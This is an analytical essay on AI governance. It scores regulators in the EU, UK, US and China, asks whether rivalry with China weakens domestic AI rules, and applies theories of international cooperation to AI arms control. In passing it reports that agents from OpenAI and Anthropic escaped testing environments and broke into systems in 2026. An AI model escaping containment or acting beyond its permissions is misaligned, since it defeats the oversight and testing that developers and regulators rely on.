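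## Whether state regulatory capacity can be measured

One scenario builder might score Australia's regulatory capacity as high because its cyber agencies are competent, while another might score it as low because the government learned of the Medicare breach only through an email from OpenAI. To treat capacity as a separate variable, they need to agree on what they are scoring.

### Five parts of capacity

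Domestic regulatory capacity has at least five parts, and outsiders can look up evidence on each. The scale below is illustrative, and bodies that fall between two descriptions get a 1 or a 3.

| Part | What to look up | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The strongest order the body can give a developer | None | Hand over documents | Withdraw a model |
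| Access to information | How the body learns what a model can do | Public sources only | Companies choose what to share | Companies must share, even before release, and the body can check |
| Technical staff | People who could test a frontier model themselves | None | A few dozen | A hundred or more, with computing power to match |
| Enforcement | Formal action against AI developers in the past two years | None | An investigation | Repeated penalties or withdrawals |
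| Independence | Who decides what the body publishes | Rulers or companies | Officials inside a ministry, who sometimes publish unwelcome findings | A body whose head ministers can't easily dismiss |

Legal authority is the easiest part to check because statutes are public. Access to information is harder to check because it doesn't depend only on legal rights. A regulator with the right to demand anything may not know what to ask for, and companies may show models early to a body with no such right because they want its opinion. One useful measure is the time between an incident and when the regulator hears of it, which was more than 83 days for the Medicare portal.

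A regulator's headcount can be a misleading measure of its capacity because testing also costs money. In July the UK's AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can understate a new model's cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A record of no penalties is also ambiguous, because the regulator may have persuaded every company to comply or may never have checked for violations.

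Independence is the most debatable of the five, since a regulator that obeys its rulers completely can still be very effective. It belongs here because capacity includes learning what developers do, and officials may avoid investigating if they fear what they would find. But scenario builders who already have an axis for regime type should probably leave it out, to avoid counting the same thing twice.

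### What existing measures count

Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman's *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021) provides one of the best general measures of state capacity. It combines about twenty indicators, such as measures of tax collection, policing and civil service quality, into one score per country for each year from 1960 to 2015. Hanson and Sigman started with three dimensions (raising revenue, keeping order and running an administration), but the indicators moved together closely enough to justify a single score.

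This gives some support to a single scale from weak to strong, at least across all countries. A government that can't collect taxes is unlikely to inspect a data centre. But the score is much less useful for comparing the few places where frontier developers work, because their governments are all fairly capable in general. None of the indicators concerns AI.

Readiness indices mostly concern the government's own use of AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranked 188 countries in its 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, using 40 indicators grouped under government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States came first, helped a great deal by its technology companies. A large AI industry therefore raises a country's score, even though it makes regulation harder. Countries also score points for things like a data protection law and a national AI strategy, but the index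 doesn't measure whether officials could test a model or stop its release.

Other researchers count laws. Stanford University's AI Index found that American states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. The count shows how interested legislators are, but a ban on faked election videos adds as much to it as a licensing system for frontier models.

Austria shows how a count of AI rules in force can rise while enforcement stays at zero. Under the EU's AI Act, which applies there, the count has gone from one to four. Bans on practices such as social scoring started in February 2025, duties for model developers in August 2025, and rules on labelling AI-generated content in August 2026. On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of real people, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)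 reports.

But member states had until August 2025 to name national authorities to enforce the Act, and in November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still hadn't chosen one, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian site 72news.ru. Ten more countries had made only provisional decisions. Countries without an authority have nobody to bring cases, however many rules there are to enforce. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that delays in setting up these authorities were one reason the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems.

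Austrians still have some protection, since they can go to court themselves and the Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly. Small countries may even prefer central supervision. Estonia's justice minister, whose country is also late in setting up AI supervision, thinks a central EU authority would be the best solution (ERR News, *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). If the EU had one, scoring Estonia by its national authority would miss most of the capacity that protects Estonians.

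Naming an enforcer in a law doesn't show that the enforcer can do the job. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023 and made its consumer protection department responsible for enforcement. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. State auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. A second review like this is probably the best way to tell whether a low count reflects compliance or weak enforcement, but such reviews are expensive and rare.

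### Four bodies at the end of 2026

**The EU's AI Office** has had strong legal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For refusing information or access, the limit is 1% or €7.5 million. Developers had duties under the Act for a year before August 2026, but the Office could not enforce them (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

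So far the Office has used the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. One set, on safety, security and outside evaluation, went to some of the most advanced developers. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but model developers who ignore one risk a fine.

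On 6 November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from testing environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

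Part of the problem is legal. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left its application to the July attack on Hugging Face unclear (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The rest is a shortage of independent checks. In November, several civil society groups told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked for the means to verify them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

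The Office now employs more than 140 people, as the Commission said in 2024 that it would (Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). Only a little over 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph notes. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and it plans about 40 more contract posts in two of its units (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

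The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department. It can't compel developers to do anything, but companies let it test their models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its roughly 100 employees have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. The institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it an additional £120 million but doesn't give the period the money covers.

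The arrangement was still voluntary on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He cited a letter in which the Institute told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

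The letter is a sign of some independence, but Burnham wanted it published because it supported his call for an international agreement, so it doesn't show what would happen to a finding that embarrassed him. The Institute's vice-chair also advises a government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and the government's planned AI biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Institute tests.

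The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It took over voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, when the center had a different name and remit. It has also published tests of Chinese models. It can't block a release or require developers to submit models for testing.

Congress let the agency spend up to $10 million on the Center in 2024, while Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million the year before. The Center must also protect American companies from foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome, so it may hesitate to publish test results that foreign regulators could use against those companies.

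The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews services before the public can use them. China requires security assessments for influential chatbots. Companies file these with the administration's local office, which checks them and passes each case to the national office. A 2024 Chinese technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should decline.

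The administration had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. In the first few months of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it acted against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. Much of this effort goes into political content. The filing rules cover services offered to the public, so a laboratory can build and use a powerful model internally without going through the review. The administration has considerable independence from companies but none from the country's rulers, because it is also the office of a Communist Party commission under another name.

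### Scoring the four

On the scale above, the four bodies might score as follows.

| Body | Legal authority | Information | Staff | Enforcement | Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Cyberspace Administration | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| EU AI Office | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

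Several of these scores are guesses. The Chinese administration publishes little about its technical staff, and the American score for staff could easily be a 1. The EU gets a 3 for information because it can compel answers but can't yet check many of them. It gets a 1 for enforcement because it has spent four months asking questions without opening a formal investigation, which is normal for a new regime. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case within months of the rules taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year.

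A planner can combine the parts of regulatory capacity in several ways. Finding a danger depends mainly on information, staff and independence, while stopping a developer depends on authority and enforcement. If every part is necessary, the overall score is the score of the weakest part.

| Body | All parts equal | Finding a danger | Stopping a developer | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
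| EU | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| UK | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| US | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

China ranks first if all parts count equally, Britain if the aim is to find dangers, and the EU if each body is judged by its weakest part. The American body never ranks first. Judging by the weakest part is arguably too harsh, since a developer may fix a flaw that the British testers report even though nobody can force it to. But averaging overrates a body that cannot act on what it finds. The margins are also thin enough that if another scorer gave the EU a 3 for independence, it would tie with China in the total and with Britain on finding dangers.

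On a single axis from weak to strong, Britain's score of 8 out of 20 is near the middle. An imaginary regulator with 4 for authority, 4 for enforcement and 0 for everything else would get the same score. British officials may be unable to stop a model they know is dangerous, whereas the imaginary regulator could stop any model but wouldn't know which one to stop. Hiring a hundred engineers would greatly improve the imaginary regulator but do little for Britain, which needs a law. Separate scores for finding and stopping dangerous models would distinguish these cases and add only one axis.

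The scores also describe individual agencies, not whole governments. The American Center scores 0 for authority and enforcement, but its parent, the Commerce Department, sent the letter that took two Anthropic models off the market in June. If the American scores for authority and enforcement rose to 3 to reflect the department's powers over exports, the total would be 11, just behind the EU. Whether the United States belongs in a weak-regulation scenario therefore depends partly on whether the scenario's builder scores the body that tests models or the whole government.

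### Whether capacity shows only in a crisis

A sceptic could object that all these scores describe normal conditions. In an emergency, a regulator with modest scores may respond better than one with excellent scores, so perhaps nobody can know a state's capacity until a crisis happens.

Aviation gives some reason to doubt that regulatory capacity can be measured. Before 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration would have scored near the top on almost any scale, and many foreign regulators relied on its certificates. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the design fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and China grounded the model two days before the United States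 did.

But some of the weakness was visible earlier. The agency had long let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, which an indicator of independent checking would have picked up. Similarly, before the run on Northern Rock in 2007, the British regulator had put the bank on a three-year cycle between full reviews, the longest available. In both cases an outsider could have found the fault before the crisis by looking at who did the checking and how often. The agencies' legal powers and size were much less informative.

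The Covid-19 pandemic directly tested one index of state capacity. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for preparedness, and both then had high death rates from Covid-19. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age and for deaths that countries had failed to count, and found that higher scores did go with lower excess mortality on average, contrary to critics who had called the index worthless. The United States remained an outlier. An index can therefore be roughly right about 190 countries and badly wrong about one, which is a problem for scenario builders who care mostly about two or three countries.

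Bank regulators have tried to get around the problem with stress tests, which estimate whether each bank would survive an imagined recession. The result depends on how bad a recession the regulators are willing to imagine. In July 2010, 84 of 91 banks passed the European test, including Ireland's two largest, and Ireland needed an international rescue four months later. An AI regulator could run similar drills, for example by having a developer report a fictional AI escape at a weekend and timing how long officials take to reach someone who can act. A regulator that writes its own drill will be tempted to make it easy.

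The incidents of 2026 were a small crisis of this kind, and some of the results can be measured. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and which of them affected Europe. Once it has the answers, it could calculate what share of them it already knew about, how many days each report took, and how often a newspaper reported the incident first.

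## Whether rivalry weakens regulation at home

A government can have skilled inspectors and strong legal powers and still leave its AI developers alone because it fears losing to a rival. The more reliably that happens, the stronger the case for combining governance strength and great-power relations into a single axis.

### How a race could weaken rules

Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that rivalry weakens regulation. Officials first describe AI as a contest for national survival. If they are right, each month gained matters more than any risk that oversight would remove, so a safety rule seems to help the enemy. Companies that dislike the rule can then oppose it on patriotic grounds. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. Hearing these arguments gives the rival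 government a reason to cut its own rules.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sees a milder version in Beijing. China's final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept the security assessments and content limits.

The same fear keeps international pledges weak, because each power worries that a binding limit would hold it back more than its rival. By Abiri's reading, the only binding commitment governments made at the 2023 Bletchley summit was to meet again. The G7's Hiroshima process relies on voluntary reports even though the G7 countries are allies, so rivalry between the great powers can't be the whole explanation.

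### Whether the sacrifice buys security

Abiri also argues that cutting rules doesn't make a country safer. Giving up rules for speed would make sense only if speed produced a lasting lead, and he finds that leads fade within months. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri also cites MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. That is weaker evidence, because the best models were by then scoring near the top of the test's range, which left little room for a gap.

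Rules would also have to slow developers enough to matter. Abiri points out that the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, so oversight can get faster. But if the American lead in AI is about seven months, as African Futures and Innovation estimates, a 9.9-month review would use up that lead. Abiri also cites Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot, which waited roughly six months for its security assessment. This shows that China is no "wild west", but also that reviews can cause long delays. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

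Defenders of fast development have three main replies. The first is that democracies must build AGI before authoritarian governments do, or those governments will decide what values it serves. The second is that researchers need the newest models to learn how to control them. The third is that a leader's advantages compound while its safety discoveries help everyone, so a country that slows down loses its position and gains little.

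Abiri answers that arriving first is worth little if others can copy or steal the model, and that researchers with full access still can't reliably fix deception in current systems. On compounding, he argues that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. This is his weakest answer, since most armies had lost interest in chemical weapons by the time countries banned them, and armies are very unlikely to lose interest in AGI. His evidence that rivals catch up quickly also comes from a period when people did most AI research. If AI takes over that work, a lead of a few months might grow.

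Scenario builders don't need to settle this, because governments may cut rules in the belief that it helps even if it doesn't.

### Do the most exposed countries regulate least?

If rivalry determines domestic rules, the countries most exposed to it should regulate AI least, and rules should loosen when tension rises. The table lists some of the main laws outside the EU.

| Place | Law | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
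|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures | Security assessments for influential public services; limits on content | In force since August 2023 |
| China | Labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content | In force since September 2025 |
| China | Amended Cybersecurity Law | General security duties, with a new clause on AI; fines up to 10 million yuan | In force since January 2026 |
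| China | Rules on human-like services | In the December 2025 draft: detect distress and addiction, remind users to take breaks, protect minors | In force since July 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois | HB 3773 | Employers may not use AI that discriminates, and must tell staff when they use it | In force since January 2026 |
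| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans | Due to start in June 2026; disputed in court |
| New York | RAISE Act | Frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Label generated content; manage risks from the largest models and high-impact uses | In force since January 2026, with fines deferred for at least a year |
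| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Companies should cooperate with government policy; no fines | In force since 2025 |

China is one of the two main rivals, yet it has had binding AI rules for longer than almost anyone else. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes Chinese companies trying to match OpenAI and Anthropic while following more regulations than their competitors do. The amended Cybersecurity Law lets officials fine a company for a first offence, when previously they could only warn it (Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed*). Most network operators must now report a serious cyber incident within four hours (Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*), whereas California generally gives AI developers 15 days.

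*2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that enforcement in China intensified in 2026, mainly over labelling and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps penalised for labelling violations.

One could defend the prediction by denying that China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the people promoting the strong version of the race story are almost all Westerners. If that is right, China's strict rules show how a state regulates before it joins a race, and they could still weaken later. But this would also mean several years of chip controls and trade disputes were not enough to loosen them.

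American states face the same rivalry with China as the federal government does, but they have regulated AI more actively. Washington has mostly left developers alone, while state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 11% of them, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. That opinion piece argues that fifty sets of rules would hand leadership to China, but the argument has not persuaded Congress to stop the states. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook*, 2026). President Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge such laws, but an executive order can't overturn them (Mondaq's *What To Expect In AI Regulation In 2026*).

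Middle powers with similar exposure to the rivalry don't always regulate AI similarly either. South Korea, Japan and Singapore all depend heavily on trade with China and security ties with the United States. Yet *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Korea's approach differs from the voluntary tools of Japan and Singapore as much as any of the three countries' approaches differs from the EU's.

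Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile fit the prediction better. They are far from the rivalry, and all four have drafted comprehensive laws with mandatory duties. They also have few AI developers who would object, and a government gives up very little by drafting a law. According to the mapping study, its data can't show whether countries with less of an AI industry have more regulatory ambition.

### Do rules loosen when tension rises?

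China has the longest record for testing the other prediction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. It finds that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens control when it feels behind. The table adds the state of relations with Washington and developments since the paper was published.

| Period | Relations with the US | How Chinese leaders saw their AI | Rules |
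|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Worsening, with a trade war from 2018 | Catching up | Very few |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Bad | Level with the US, or ahead in some fields | Strict, especially on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Bad, with chip controls from October 2022 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer, and a planned national AI law delayed |
| Since early 2025 | A tariff war, then summits | At the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Stricter, on labelling and human-like services |

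Relations were bad or getting worse in the first three periods, while the rules went from few to strict to softer. China's view of its own position explains these changes much better than relations do. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a bigger lead lets a team be more careful, except that Beijing used its confidence mostly to control information.

The economy could also explain the changes in China's AI regulation. Growth was 8.4% in 2021, during the strict period, and 3.1% in 2022, when the softening began. The two explanations implied different policies in 2025, when DeepSeek made Chinese leaders confident about AI while the economy stayed weak. The Carnegie Endowment thought this would make Beijing's next moves harder to predict. The rules have become stricter since, which suggests that technological confidence matters more than the economy, though this is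 only one case. Beijing is still trying to help developers too. On 26 November its data agency began consulting on rules meant to improve AI companies' use of data, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

Rivalry doesn't easily explain the American reporting order either, which Biden introduced and Trump revoked. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who said Biden's senior officials privately calculated every move on AI to stay ahead of China. A week after Trump revoked the order, DeepSeek's success shook American markets, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke it. In this case, at least, rivalry provided a new justification for a decision Trump had already made.

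### Which rules give way

Rivalry may still weaken some kinds of regulation. The clearest evidence is the White House's March 2026 framework for federal AI legislation. It would stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development affects foreign policy and national security. It would leave in place general state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud (National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026). A draft federal bill in June also proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

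China was similarly selective when it softened its rules in 2023, keeping those on content and security. Abiri himself describes the changes as narrow and aimed at protecting the speed of development. The requirement that a chatbot follow the party line inconveniences its developer but may not delay the next model by much.

California and New York have passed rules for frontier developers despite the supposed race with China. These laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and don't require prior approval. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. More generally, state legislators have retreated from their broadest proposals after governors called them too onerous for the industry, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). These governors may have worried more about employers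 leaving their states than about competition with China.

Rivalry can also make rules stricter, usually to keep technology or secrets from the other side. In 1946 Congress made the American government the sole owner of the country's fissile material and restricted nuclear information so tightly that even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, lost access. Today's American chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), but they also restrict American chipmakers. Even Biden's reporting order, which was meant to improve safety, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

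A race can therefore lead a government to loosen rules on building models while tightening rules on who may use them. The Trump administration had promised companies light regulation, but its June letter took two of Anthropic's models off the market. A month earlier, Trump was reportedly considering government oversight of new models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Other explanations

Companies would lobby against costly rules even if China had no AI industry. In his notes for Senate testimony in 2018, well before the current race, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 the White House asked the industry which AI rules to cut and received hundreds of comments, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025). In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel (2025) accuses AI companies of exaggerating when they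 present regulation as surrender to China. Brakel campaigns for stricter rules, but Abiri quotes similar arguments from the companies' own submissions.

The effect of rivalry on regulation is hard to separate from the effect of ideology because the same people often favour both light regulation and a race with China. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans said it was important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. A Republican government might therefore talk more about China and regulate less without the first causing the second.

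Voters don't seem to be demanding weaker regulation for the sake of competing with China. In an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public also likes the idea of winning, so poll results depend partly on whether the question mentions the tradeoff. Among seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. If rivalry weakens rules in China and the United States, it probably does so through officials and companies rather than public demand.

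Incidents can make rivalry and regulation appear linked when neither causes the other. After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, and Australia announced a regulator for frontier developers. Cooperation and regulation both increased that autumn, but the incidents might explain both increases.

The closest studies don't measure the effect of rivalry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions chosen for variety, so it can't show what is typical. A better test would use a sudden change in rivalry, such as the DeepSeek shock of January 2025, and compare what happened to American state bills on frontier models and on consumer protection. If rivalry weakens rules, the frontier bills should have failed or been narrowed more often afterwards, especially in states with large AI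 companies. California's history fits this only partly, since Newsom rejected a stricter frontier bill before the shock and signed a weaker one after.

On this evidence, rivalry probably makes national governments more reluctant to slow frontier development but has little visible effect on content and consumer rules. A scenario builder using morphological analysis should therefore keep worlds that combine high rivalry with strict domestic rules. A possible candidate for removal is high rivalry combined with a licensing system that requires developers to prove a frontier model is safe before they build it. Neither the United States nor China has such a system, but rivalry may not be the reason, since the EU is hardly in the race and doesn't have one either.

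## Whether rivals can cooperate, and what each theory of international relations assumes

In 1903 a British officer assessed a railway planned near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, or if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the officer never considered the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased his analysis.

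Scenario builders can make the same mistake with AI. To set a scale for international coordination, they have to decide what could make rivals cooperate and how far they would go. Their answer depends on a theory of international relations, even if they don't have one in mind.

### Four theories of cooperation

Realists start from the premise that no world government can enforce promises between states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that each state must therefore look after its own security. Joseph Grieco added in 1988 that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more. Realists can still explain some agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, stability and disarmament as reasons governments negotiate, and finds all three behind the 1972 treaty on missile defences. On a scenario axis for great-power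 relations, the most cooperative outcome a realist would expect is a narrow deal that each side can check for itself.

Liberal institutionalists agree that states are selfish but think institutions can make cooperation worthwhile. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions give governments information about one another, make deals easier to reach and give each side a reputation to protect. The repeated game in RAND's model works in a similar way. An institutionalist would place a scenario higher on the great-power relations axis if the rivals had regular meetings, inspectors and joint bodies.

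Constructivists think that a state's interests depend on how it sees itself and others. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued that the lack of a world government doesn't by itself make states enemies. He later observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten Americans less than five North Korean ones. On this view, coordination on AI could improve without any change in technology or military power, for example if officials in rival states came to see loss of control over AI as a shared threat.

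Other theories consider politics within the state. Robert Putnam's article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes leaders who bargain at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Putnam called the set of deals that could win approval at home the "win-set". If the two countries' win-sets don't overlap, they can't reach an agreement, even if both leaders want one. But a small win-set can help a leader get better terms, because he can truthfully say that his legislature would reject anything less.

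GO-Science's 2026 axis has strategic competition at both ends but common standards only at the top, which roughly fits institutionalism. African Futures and Innovation argues that rules must wait until neither superpower is far ahead, which is closer to realism.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis explains why even states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. Much of what a state does for its own security makes others less secure, which he calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any country with a coast.

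How bad the security dilemma gets depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell the weapons apart** | World 1: doubly dangerous, with arms races and reasons to strike first | World 2: the dilemma exists, but both sides can often feel safe enough |
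| **States can tell them apart** | World 3: no dilemma, but aggression is possible and its preparation gives warning | World 4: doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history resembles World 2. His example of World 4 is two superpowers that rely on submarine-launched missiles. Those missiles could destroy a city in retaliation, but they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and weren't much use against other submarines. Each side could therefore build more of them without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

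Leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter more than the technology itself. Europe before 1914 looked like World 1 because its leaders thought attack had a big advantage. Jervis argues that it would have been in World 4 if they had understood their own weapons. He also thinks that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realised how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were. So scenario builders should consider officials' beliefs about AI as well as engineers' knowledge of it.

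### Where AI might fall

AI probably belongs in the top row for now. A data centre that trains a medical model looks much the same from outside as one that trains a model to break into computers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting a widely used technology also reveals a lot about other things. Both factors make arms control difficult for AI.

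Whether attack has the advantage is more disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues imply that it does, since they expect missiles would get through to any data centre above ground. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if both sides search a program for flaws, a defender who can find and fix nearly all of them leaves the attacker few to exploit.

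The size of a lead matters as well. Jervis thinks the dilemma depends most on how much a state loses if it cooperates while the other side cheats. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what other powers intended because the sea protected it, whereas Austria had strong neighbours and worried about every disturbance. If laboratories can copy a breakthrough within months, as Abiri's evidence suggests, a government that trusted a cheat would fall only months behind and could behave more like Britain. If AI starts to speed up its own development, every government would have as much reason to worry as Austria did.

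Governments might be able to move AI into the bottom row. Some proposed agreements would limit how fast chips can exchange data. These chips could still run finished models for customers but would be poor at training large ones, so a data centre full of them would worry a rival less. The comparison with submarines is imperfect, because a finished model can also write malicious code or do AI research.

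### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals would both save money if they agreed to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections because the inspections that prove compliance can also expose other secrets, such as where a base is weakest. They point out that fear of secret cheating, a common explanation for the lack of agreements, is not enough on its own, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

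An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, which ignores the lower value of future gains, shows how much monitoring the first condition requires. A state keeps its promise if

[p + m × (1 − p)] × value of the deal ≥ p × gain from success − cost of cheating.

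Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, which also reveals it, and m is the chance that monitors catch a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10%, the deal is worth 10 and cheating costs 1. If success is worth 60, cheating has an expected gain of 5, and m must be at least 44% to deter it. If success is worth 100, m must be at least 89%. A deal on superintelligence would need very good monitoring because success might be worth an enormous amount to a cheater. A state that could safely accept only enough inspection to catch 60% of violations would sign the deal when success is worth 60 but refuse it when success is worth 100.

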